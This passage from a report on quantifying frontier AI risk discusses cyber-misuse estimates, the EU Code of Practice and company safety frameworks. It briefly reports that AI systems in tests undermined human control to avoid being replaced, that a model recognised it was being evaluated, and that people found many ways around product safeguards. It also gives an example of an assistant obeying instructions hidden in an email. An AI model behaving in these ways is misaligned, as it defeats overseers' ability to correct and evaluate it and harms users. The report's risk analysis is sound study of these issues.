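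There is little evidence on the size of the effect. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* gives no measurement of how often AI systems fail together and describes methods for modelling such failures as a crucial need. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* found in 2025 that published attempts to quantify AI risk tended to overlook dependence between events. Researchers could measure part of the effect by giving the same difficult cases to several products and comparing how often two products fail on the same case when they share a model and when they don't. Until they do, an assessor can calculate the risk twice, once assuming that failures are independent and once assuming that they always coincide. If both results lead to the same decision, that decision doesn't depend on the missing figure.

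### Adding up different risks

Dependence also makes it hard to judge a system's total risk, because even scenarios within one field can overlap. One of the nine cyber models by Murray and colleagues covers criminals who steal and sell passwords. Much of the damage occurs only when a buyer uses the passwords, for example in a ransomware attack, so adding it to the results of a separate ransomware model could count the same attack twice. The team suggests linking such models so that one feeds into the next. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total risk from cyber attacks, because the team often narrowed a scenario to make its estimate more accurate.

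Developers face the same problem across fields. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, as of April 2026 their safety frameworks mostly dealt with whether each individual risk was acceptable, and often did not explicitly address the total. Suppose a company accepts up to a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each of ten fields. At those limits, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 per cent if they always happen together, 9.6 per cent if they are independent and 10 per cent if they never coincide. The company could therefore meet every limit and still run nearly ten times the risk that any one limit allows.

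Safety engineers have methods for combining risks, such as weighted sums. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that few researchers have examined whether these methods suit the most advanced AI. The harms are very different, including financial losses from cyber attacks, deaths from biological weapons, loss of trust in institutions and violations of rights, and some are much easier to quantify than others. A weighted sum needs a common unit, so the objection to Novelli and colleagues' formula for weighing rights applies here too.

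Another established principle, "globally at least equivalent", lets an organisation accept a higher risk in one place if it achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. An AI developer might use it to argue that stronger safeguards against biological weapons make up for weaker ones against cyber attacks. But different people may bear the two risks, and the safeguards may depend on each other. If both rely on the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, one trick that gets around the training could defeat both. The reduction in biological risk would then disappear just when an attacker was exploiting the extra cyber risk it was meant to offset.

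It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. Such a rule is practical because a developer can stop a release without comparing deaths with lost privacy or estimating how the risks depend on each other. But it doesn't help when ten risks each fall just below their limits.

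## What did the first quantified models of AI misuse find?

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues applied the four-factor method to nine kinds of cyber attack. For each, they estimated the expected damage per year at three levels of AI capability: no AI, the best systems of October 2025, and an imagined system that could solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. They call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Much of what they learned is about the process of estimating, because human experts and language models gave very different answers to the same questions.

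### Nine scenarios

| Attacker | Victim | Aim | Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Small company or regional bank | Fraud | Higher (largest rise) |
| Group of one to three | Clinic, school or law firm | Extortion with stolen data | Higher |
| Group of one to three | Small or medium company | Sale of stolen passwords | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Disruption of online services | Higher |
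| Gang of about ten | Small or medium company | Ransom | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Large company | Ransom | Lower |
| Leading state-level hackers | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state-level hackers | Large electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Defence contractor | Espionage | Lower |

The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, the ransom attacks on small companies, and doing so took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other scenarios, the team asked Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented security experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked its estimates for implausible values. Claude also estimated the ransom scenario so the team could compare its answers with the specialists'.

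With AI at its October 2025 capability, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was significantly higher still with the imagined system. The results showed no consistent difference in how much AI helped weak and strong attackers.

No single factor explains the rises. The number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage per attack each mattered a great deal in some scenarios and little in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure to carry them out.

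Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets. For ransom attacks, it mostly did not. The estimated number of successful attacks rose a lot for small companies and only modestly for large ones. For electricity companies, the estimated number of attackers grew faster for large companies than for small ones, but the estimated number of successful attacks grew more slowly.

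### Why two estimates fell

The two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce harm were ransom attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts thought this was because the AI of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they acknowledged that the best state hackers would know how to limit such problems, and attackers who find a tool unhelpful can stop using it.

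A second cause is that the simulated experts often changed the shape of the uncertainty ranges. The baseline ranges the team gave them were sometimes wide and lopsided, with a small chance of very high values. The simulated experts often answered with much narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which alone can lower an average.

Suppose the baseline best guess for damage per attack is $1 million, and the fitted curve runs from $0.5 million to $10 million. The PERT distribution's mean is then (0.5 + 4 × 1 + 10) / 6, or about $2.4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the typical damage to $1.2 million, with a range of $0.9 million to $1.5 million. The mean is now (0.9 + 4 × 1.2 + 1.5) / 6 = $1.2 million. The calculation halves the expected damage even though the simulated expert estimated that AI makes attacks 20 per cent more damaging.

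Smaller falls in several factors can also produce a larger fall in the total, because the factors are multiplied together. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell below the baseline. If each fell by 10 per cent, the total would fall by about a third, since 0.9⁴ is 0.66.

The team could test this explanation by giving each new estimate a range with the same proportions as the baseline range. In the example, the mean with AI would then be $2.9 million, 20 per cent above the baseline. Until someone runs this test, the two falls are weak evidence that AI hinders any attacker.

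The same effect lowered individual factors in the scenarios about data theft, password sales and disrupted services, but other factors offset it, so the rises in those scenarios may be too small. Murray and colleagues suggest that their results are more useful for directions and priorities than for exact amounts. That is usually sensible, but narrower ranges can reverse the direction of a result as well as change its size.

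### People and language models compared

Human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities for the steps of the attack in the ransom scenario that both groups estimated. The simulated experts' estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. The two groups agreed much less on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 per cent lower. Their estimates of the rise in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

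This can happen because the total is a product of the estimates. If the simulated experts put the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack each 54 per cent below the human figures, the total is about a tenth as large (0.46³ ≈ 0.1), even if the two groups agree on the chance of success. An underestimate of 6 per cent at each of six steps would lower the total by only 31 per cent.

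Part of the gap comes from the most pessimistic human answers, which pulled the human average above the middle half of the human distribution. For example, if eight experts each expect $20 million of damage and a ninth expects $1 billion, the average is $129 million, more than six times what most of them expect. The ninth expert may be wrong, or may have thought of a disaster that the others missed. Reporting the median as well would show how much of a total depends on one or two people.

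The disagreement over quantities also casts doubt on the finding that no factor dominates, because language models supplied the estimates for eight scenarios. Suppose human experts would expect AI to triple the number of attempts and double the chance of success. Attempts would then account for 61 per cent of the rise on the logarithmic scale. If simulated experts agreed on the chance of success but put the number of attempts 50 per cent lower, that share would fall to 37 per cent. A government that relied on the second figure might spend too little on catching gangs and too much on protecting companies.

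Neither the language model nor the human experts were fully consistent. The language model sometimes estimated less harm from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although under the instructions such a system could also do every easier task. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every task. Overall, the human estimates rose steadily with difficulty, but the experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to make their answers rise.

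### How well did experts know their own uncertainty?

An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to doubt it and would normally give a wide range of plausible values. For each human expert, Murray and colleagues therefore calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. A correlation of 1 means the expert's ranges always widened as the guesses moved away from the group, and 0 means the two were unrelated.

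The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. For the expert who scored 0.08, the width of a range was almost no help in predicting whether colleagues would agree with the guess. This matters because an overconfident outlier has as much influence on the simulation as a careful expert.

Nobody knows the true values, so the test measures whether experts respond to disagreement. A low score doesn't prove that an expert was wrong, because a specialist who has investigated ransom cases may have good reason to be confident in an unusual answer. All nine people could also be far from the truth.

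The five simulated experts differed less from one another than the human experts did, and the width of their ranges was, on average, less closely related to how far their estimates were from the group's. One language model playing five roles may not produce five independent opinions. A second round of estimates, which often helps people, did not improve the model's answers.

Using models from several companies might not solve this either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The average answer was 10.2 per cent, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Human experts do not agree this closely. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 5.5 percentage points among the older half of the models and 3.4 among the newer half. Answers also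 rose with the model's price, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. An analyst who saw only the narrow spread could mistake agreement caused by similar training for good evidence.

### What counted as current AI

The October 2025 setting was based on two benchmark scores. On Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. The team counted the tasks Anthropic did not run as failures, which gave the model a score of 48 per cent. On BountyBench, the best published result was from OpenAI's o3, which solved five tasks when allowed three tries at each.

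o3 was hard to place on a scale of difficulty because the five tasks it had solved were not the five easiest. The team ranked all 47 tasks from easiest to hardest and added up the ranks of those five: 3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113. They then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. The ranks of the first 14 add up to 105, so the risk model treats o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of them, along with three much harder tasks. By the same rule, a system that could solve only the hardest task would be treated as able to solve the nine easiest.

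The human and simulated experts also gave estimates for slightly different systems, because the human experts saw fewer tasks. For Cybench, the human estimates describe a system that can solve tasks up to number 11 in difficulty, and the simulated estimates describe one that can solve tasks up to number 19. For BountyBench, the team based the human estimates on a task that the study's text ranks as number 13 and its table ranks as number 16. If 16 is correct, the rule called for a much easier task, number 3, which would probably have lowered the human estimate. The difference in systems doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups, because they also disagreed about the imagined system, for which both had judged the same hardest tasks.

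### What newer scores do to the forecasts

Cybench scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks in 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a perfect score on the 35 tasks the company ran. Any factor that experts tied to Cybench should therefore now have the value they gave for the imagined system.

BountyBench is harder to interpret. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still listed a best score of no more than 5 of 47 tasks, about the same as o3's. Murray and colleagues had already warned that the public results lacked newer models, so this score probably understates what current systems can do. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, which no system had managed before 2026.

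A forecast that used both published scores would fall between the study's two AI levels, and the true position is probably nearer the higher one. The missing BountyBench scores matter more than the Cybench ones because the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench difficulty.

Even new scores would not help for long, because a benchmark cannot measure ability beyond its hardest task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes confusion over whether Claude Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Many of the first comparisons used benchmarks on which both were close to the maximum score, but the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks on software flaws. A risk model based on such benchmarks would give both systems the same forecast.

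### Do benchmark scores tell experts anything?

The forum commenter who preferred to ask experts directly about total damage doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about a system like Claude Mythos Preview. Experts asked this way could also account for reactions that the formula leaves out. The number of attacks may soar if they become very profitable, and as losses mount, companies will improve their defences and governments may step in.

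The modellers answered that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. They also cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a question led to better estimates, but said the findings may not apply to AI. They weren't sure whether the estimates are still better after the narrow answers are multiplied together. They also conceded that the assumption of fixed defences is probably the biggest weakness of their risk models.

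The modellers also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The commenter replied that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers' formula hides this. The modellers suspected that people who give different totals are often imagining different attacks, which a detailed scenario prevents. They accepted that a mixture of interpretations might give a better average, and hoped to try both approaches, using the direct answers to correct the detailed ones.

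The human experts' discussion of the ransom scenario supports the commenter's doubts about benchmarks. Several thought that the main barrier to joining a ransom gang is not technical, since established gangs ask for a deposit and rely on their reputation. Others said that criminals already set demands according to what a company can afford. A hacking test measures neither of these things. The experts also found it hard to judge whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. Some argued that AI abilities improve together less than they used to, because developers now concentrate training on science and code. Murray and colleagues settled part of this dispute in advance by telling the language model that AI abilities are generally correlated across fields.

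Direct questions have weaknesses too. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for the chance of each level of harm without breaking it into a chain of steps, and readers can't tell from the answers whether the experts had the same events in mind. A fair test would ask the same people both kinds of question about an attack that later becomes well documented.

### How much does cybercrime cost already?

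Estimating the harm AI adds requires a figure for existing harm. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) worked with GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, to produce one for cybercrime. Their technical report, *Global Cybercrime Damages*, combines a survey of British businesses, a survey of Americans and figures on security spending. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the total at about $500 billion a year. Individuals lose about $200 billion, businesses lose or spend another $200 billion because of attacks, and extra spending on defence adds $100 billion.

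The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Reported losses are far lower. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in 2024 from about 860,000 complaints, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats that total as a lower bound.

It is hard to check a forecast against total losses because the total is so uncertain. A rise of $1 billion would be 0.2 per cent of $500 billion, and a rise of $10 billion would be 2 per cent. Neither would be visible when the true total could be anywhere from a fifth of that figure to twice as much. Even a rise of $100 billion, which Saeri and colleagues' experts would have counted as a catastrophe, is only 20 per cent. Repeating the same survey every year could make a change easier to detect than the interval suggests, because many errors would stay the same from year to year, but researchers would still need to work out how much of the change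 came from AI.

### A $68 billion estimate

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the $500 billion baseline in a simpler version of the four-factor method. It estimates that attackers would cause about $67.9 billion of additional damage a year if anyone could use a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public interface. Anthropic instead released that model to participants in Project Glasswing.

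The paper's four researchers chose most of the inputs themselves, without a panel of experts, and didn't calculate a range of uncertainty. They also adjusted their figures for each type of attack so that the baseline totaled $500 billion. Common crimes such as email fraud account for 73 per cent of the added harm, but this share follows from how the researchers divided the baseline.

The estimate leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. The researchers calculated how much this omission might matter for common crimes, where they expect defensive AI to be most advanced.

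| Share of the added harm from common crime that defenders prevent | Total added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

All these amounts change in proportion to the baseline. With a baseline of $100 billion, the first figure would be $13.6 billion and the last about $3.7 billion. The paper's firmest claim, that public access would add more than $1 billion a year, still holds after both changes. It depends on the researchers' assumptions about how often attackers would use the system and succeed with it, but not on a precise forecast.

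### Biological weapons and loss of control

The same paper applies the method to biological weapons, describing a chain of six stages, but produces no estimate because the researchers find too little evidence to put numbers on the chain. They give no values for the number of attempted attacks per year or the casualties an attack would cause.

Modelling an attack as a chain of stages shows why an AI's high score on a biology test is hard to interpret. Some stages mainly require information, which a language model can supply, while others require materials and practical skill. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at an informational stage from 20 to 80 per cent, and the chance of completing all the others is one in 1,000. The overall chance quadruples, but only from 0.02 to 0.08 per cent. It would be higher if AI also helped with the practical stages, or if attackers could choose among several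 ways to complete one of them. Most tests focus on the informational stages, so analysts know least about the stages that hold attackers back.

Researchers have made less progress in quantifying loss of control, in which AI systems escape human oversight. For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), eight experts ranked scenarios in which AI systems persuade people to weaken that oversight, and estimated how often these might happen and how much harm they would do. Because there were so few experts and no past cases, the estimates are better for comparing scenarios than for predicting damage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does not use probabilities. One of its methods maps who controls what in an organisation to find unsafe decisions, and the other is used to find danger that builds up through ordinary variations in daily work, without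 any single failure.

GovAI has continued with two reports on cyber attacks, which its *Threat Modeling* page dates to July 2026. One covers computer worms that damage data, and the other, by Matthew van der Merwe, covers the American power grid. To be catastrophic, an attack on the grid would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyber attack on a grid has caused. Like the sabotage of uranium plants by amateurs, such an attack has no usable baseline.

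### Checking forecasts against events

Murray and colleagues have not yet tested their nine risk models against incident data, a step they consider essential. Jackson and colleagues explain why this will be difficult even for ordinary cybercrime. Analysts can compare a flood risk model with flood records, but published estimates of cyber losses vary widely. Records of attacks rarely show whether the attackers used AI, and ransom payments fluctuate from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. There are no outcomes from catastrophic attacks to compare with forecasts, and the forecasts are meant to prevent such attacks.

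Analysts can still look for faults in a risk model. If they vary one uncertain input over its plausible range and the total hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. They can also compare several models with different structures. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models with very different totals may still be useful if both rank the same safeguard first. That agreement would be less reassuring if both models took their estimates from the same language model.

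Some parts of the December 2025 study could be tested sooner than its totals. One result implies that AI should increase successful ransom attacks on small companies much more than on large ones. Researchers could compare the two trends in incident records without knowing the total cost of cybercrime. Small companies may report a smaller share of their attacks, but the comparison would still be valid if that share stays about the same over time.

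## Which layers do developers and regulators measure?

Very few companies or regulators estimate the harm from an AI model in dollars or lives, as Murray and colleagues did for cyber attacks. Developers mostly test what a model can do, which is a driver of hazard, and use the result to decide which safeguards it needs. European regulators have built on that practice but also expect developers to estimate the risk itself.

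### The EU's named risks

Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from the models' most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Independent experts led the drafting. Every company that signs the chapter has to assess four risks:

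- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

These are risk types in the second sense, categories of harm that AI might cause. Their definitions include some of the factors from the cyber models. For weapons and cyber attacks, the dangers include a model that makes it much easier for new attackers to start, which raises the number of actors, and a model that lets attacks do much more harm, which raises the damage per successful attack.

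Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, including threats to privacy and non-discrimination. A company therefore always has to analyse the risk of biological weapons, but it analyses discrimination in depth only if it first concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of it. Novelli and colleagues, by contrast, count such rights among the main things exposed to AI risk.

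### Thirty-seven sources of risk

The Code lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances. A capability is something a model can do, such as find flaws in software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as make up facts or resist changes to its goals. An affordance is something its deployment lets it do, such as send email. The office assistant that forwards a confidential file needs all three: the skill to find the file, a tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email, and access to the outbox.

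The sources fit the four determinants as follows.

| Determinant | Sources in the Code | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | All capabilities and propensities; access to tools; speed and scale; opacity; interaction with other AI systems; use for unsuitable tasks; the balance between attackers and defenders | 30 |
| Exposure | The number of business users and end users | 1 |
| Vulnerability | The vulnerability of the social or natural environment that the model may affect | 1 |
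| Response | Human oversight; release strategy; how easily people can remove the guardrails; how easily they can steal the model; security of the infrastructure | 5 |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the balance between attackers and defenders belongs partly under response. The number of entries under each determinant also doesn't show how much weight an assessor should give it. Even so, a company that worked down the list would spend far more time on the model than on the people it might harm.

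The same emphasis appears in a shortcut for new models. A company can skip parts of the assessment if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't matter for the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different scenario and have no other reason to think the risk has materially increased. A new model with the same scores but a hundred times as many users would meet the benchmark condition. Only the last condition, which depends on the company's own judgement, would catch the growth in exposure.

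### From a scenario to a decision

A full assessment under the Code resembles the method of Murray and colleagues. The company writes scenarios for each risk, gathers background information such as incident records, and tests the model. It then models the risk by specifying the pathways to harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

A company may give the estimate as a range of percentages and euros, a cell in a grid, or a single word such as "moderate". A single word doesn't show which determinant produced it.

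The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must set tiers defined by capability, and it may add propensities or risk estimates to the definitions. The company must therefore estimate the risk and take the estimate into account, but the tiers it sets in advance can be based on capability alone, such as performance on a hacking test.

Other parts of the procedure cover more of the layered model. The company has to justify that each individual risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable, though the Code contains no method for combining the risks. In its report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, the company also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a "fully elicited" model, whose abilities testers have drawn out as far as they can. These are close to net risk and intrinsic risk,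 respectively. The public sees at most a summary of the report.

### A voluntary code and a binding law

Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act. The Act's duties bind them either way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

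The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order safeguards and require a company to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. However, officials prefer to start with informal technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

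In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Such requests come before formal proceedings, so they don't show that a company has broken the law. In the layered model's terms, the first set was mainly about hazard and response.

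The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers a part of response that no test of a model can measure. It explains how companies should divide four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. If a monitoring system flags a dangerous conversation at night and nobody has the job of acting on it, the safeguard doesn't work in practice.

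The law also counts a model as posing systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This measure is further from harm than any test score, because computing power is at best evidence of capability, and capability is only one driver of hazard. In a statement on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it and consider other criteria, including capabilities.

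### What companies promise

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

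Most companies set their thresholds on capabilities. OpenAI, for example, distinguishes "High" and "Critical" levels. One of its thresholds for AI that improves AI is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Most thresholds are much vaguer. If a framework refers only to "meaningful uplift" for attackers, the company can decide after the test how much help is meaningful.

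The other layers get less attention:

- **Attackers.** Ten of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring outside changes, such as attackers becoming more skilled. If the number of criminal gangs doubled, the risk from an unchanged model would rise without any capability threshold registering it.
- **Safeguards.** Companies describe filters and monitoring, but none sets a measurable standard, such as a rule that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round a filter may succeed.
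- **Harm.** No company says how much risk it will accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI draws a line at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion for some kinds of misuse. Neither gives a probability, and without one the line can't settle whether to release a model that has a small chance of contributing to such a disaster.
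- **Unlisted risks.** No company commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

Cohere, which came last overall, is one of the few companies to rate the likelihood and severity of different harms, though only in words from "Low" to "Very High".

The scores measure how closely the documents match SaferAI's idea of good risk management. SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks, G42's. A company may do more or less in practice than it promises. The ranking also depends on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The gaps in the list above are more reliable than the ranking, because a reader can check whether a document contains a number.

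### Whose baseline?

OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to consider competitors' actions when judging their own safeguards. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without them, because the added risk from its own model would be small.

This changes the baseline from a world without AI to a world that already has other developers' AI. In the earlier ransom example, AI raised the expected harm from $10 million to $28.5 million a year. Suppose that gangs need only one strong model to cause this increase. The first developer to release one without safeguards adds $18.5 million of harm a year. Later releases add nothing because the gangs already have what they need. Each later developer can therefore truthfully report no increase, although the total is still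 $28.5 million.

The argument is sound for a single company that can't influence the others, because withholding a model that adds no harm protects nobody and may deprive users of something useful. The argument fails when companies anticipate one another's releases, because each may relax its safeguards in the expectation that the others will too. A regulator concerned with total risk needs to measure against the original baseline.

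### Revisions in 2026

Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so its 34 per cent applies to an older version. In July, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety work fits the EU's Code (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) notes that some companies revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds or when new rules took effect. Such a revision may correct a badly chosen threshold or simply move an inconvenient one. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 omitted. The company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Signatories of the EU's Code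 must log how and why they changed their frameworks, which should make it easier to tell corrections from changes made for convenience.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Under the EU's Code, teams that test a model should, where appropriate, get a version with as few safeguards as possible, such as one not trained to refuse harmful requests.

Testing such a version on a hacking exercise like those in Cybench leaves out most of the factors that would decide the outcome of a real attack.

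| Part of the risk | In the test | In a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| The AI developer's safeguards (response) | Off | The model may refuse, or the developer may block the user |
| The victim's security staff (response) | None active | They may notice the intruder and shut down access |
| People and assets (exposure, vulnerability) | None | Customers, patients, money |

The score therefore measures hazard without accounting for the response. Even if a model could get into the clinic in the earlier event tree every time, only 10 per cent of its attacks would succeed, because the alarm and the backups would stop the rest.

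A persistent attacker can try again, though, so the number of attempts also matters, and it depends partly on the resources each one takes. In the four-factor formula, the test mainly provides evidence about the chance of success. Estimating the number of attackers and the damage requires other evidence.

Testers have good reasons to remove the safeguards. Singapore AISI reports that people in one large competition found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. Also, if a test with everything switched on produced no harmful output, it could not show whether the model had failed at the task or the filter had blocked it. To estimate the net risk, the developer would have to run the same test again with defenders and safeguards active and compare the results. The EU's Code requires signatories to do part of this by testing how well their safeguards withstand attempts to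 defeat them.

### Low risk for one reason

A judgement that a risk is low can also rest on a single layer. The Singapore Consensus states that today's AI systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control, although there is growing evidence of relevant abilities, such as evading oversight, acquiring money and computing power, and carrying out cyber attacks.

Findings on the other layers are less reassuring. In some test scenarios, AI systems have already used their limited abilities to undermine human control, for example to avoid being replaced. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' plans for reducing risk were weakest on safeguards against loss of control, with a median score of 6 per cent.

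The capability is low, the propensity is uncertain and the response is weak. Detroit was in a similar position in the heatwave simulations, where mild weather made up for a shortage of air conditioning. An assessor who recorded only "low risk" for Detroit would miss how much that rating depended on the weather.

Limits on a model's capabilities can also disappear quickly, as the rise in Cybench scores shows. Hacking is only one of the abilities that matter for loss of control, and the others may improve at a different pace. Still, a safety argument that rests on one layer needs to specify when and under what conditions it holds. Signatories of the EU's Code have to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For loss of control, the obvious condition is the arrival of a substantially more capable model.

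### Capability thresholds or harm thresholds?

The strongest reason to measure capability is that it can rule out a danger. If a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, it adds nothing to that risk, regardless of who uses it or how weak its filters are. Assessors then don't need to study the attackers, victims or safeguards. They can also run the test before release, when there are no users to study, and repeat it on each new model. Human experts needed eight weeks and about $10,000 to estimate a single ransom scenario. Running a model on an existing benchmark is usually much cheaper, although writing a good benchmark is hard.

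This reasoning depends on tests that can prove an ability is absent. The Singapore Consensus states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound, because a better prompt or better tools might draw out something worse. Some models also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found so many signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended.

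A capability threshold is also less useful once a model has crossed it. By mid-2026, several developers had reported that they could no longer rule out a "high" level of biological or cyber risk. The safety of those models then depends on response, and no company in SaferAI's assessment had set a measurable standard for it.

A harm threshold would cover every layer. A government could, for instance, apply the same yearly limit on a model's expected damage to every developer, and a company could meet it with a weaker model, better filters or fewer users. But human and simulated experts' estimates of the added harm in one well-studied cyber scenario differed by more than a factor of ten, and there is too little evidence for any estimate for biological weapons. A company that calculates its own expected harm can also choose favourable assumptions, as with the legal grid.

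A company or regulator can combine the two by first deciding how much harm is tolerable, then deriving capability thresholds from that. Each level of capability then has a matching safeguard standard. Stelling and colleagues assess frameworks against this approach. Suppose a regulator will accept $2 million a year of added harm from the ransom attacks in the earlier example, and experts estimate the added harm at three levels of capability if every gang has full access to the model.

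| Score on the hacking test | Added harm with full access | Largest share of gangs that may get access |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1 million | No limit needed |
| Medium | $5 million | 40% |
| High | $18.5 million | 11% |

The last column is the tolerable harm divided by the added harm. The developer still runs a cheap test before release, but the result now leads to a specific requirement, and anyone who disagrees can dispute the $2 million, the experts' estimates or the evidence about access. The estimates are still uncertain: if the true harm at the high level were ten times the estimate, only about 1 per cent of gangs could have access. A cautious regulator would build in a margin, as the EU's Code requires.

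None of the 12 companies had shown that its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. Google DeepMind came closest by explaining why particular capabilities call for particular levels of security.

### Guarantees beside probabilities

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. These older industries all combine probabilistic assessments of the broad range of risks with deterministic guarantees against events that society considers unacceptable.

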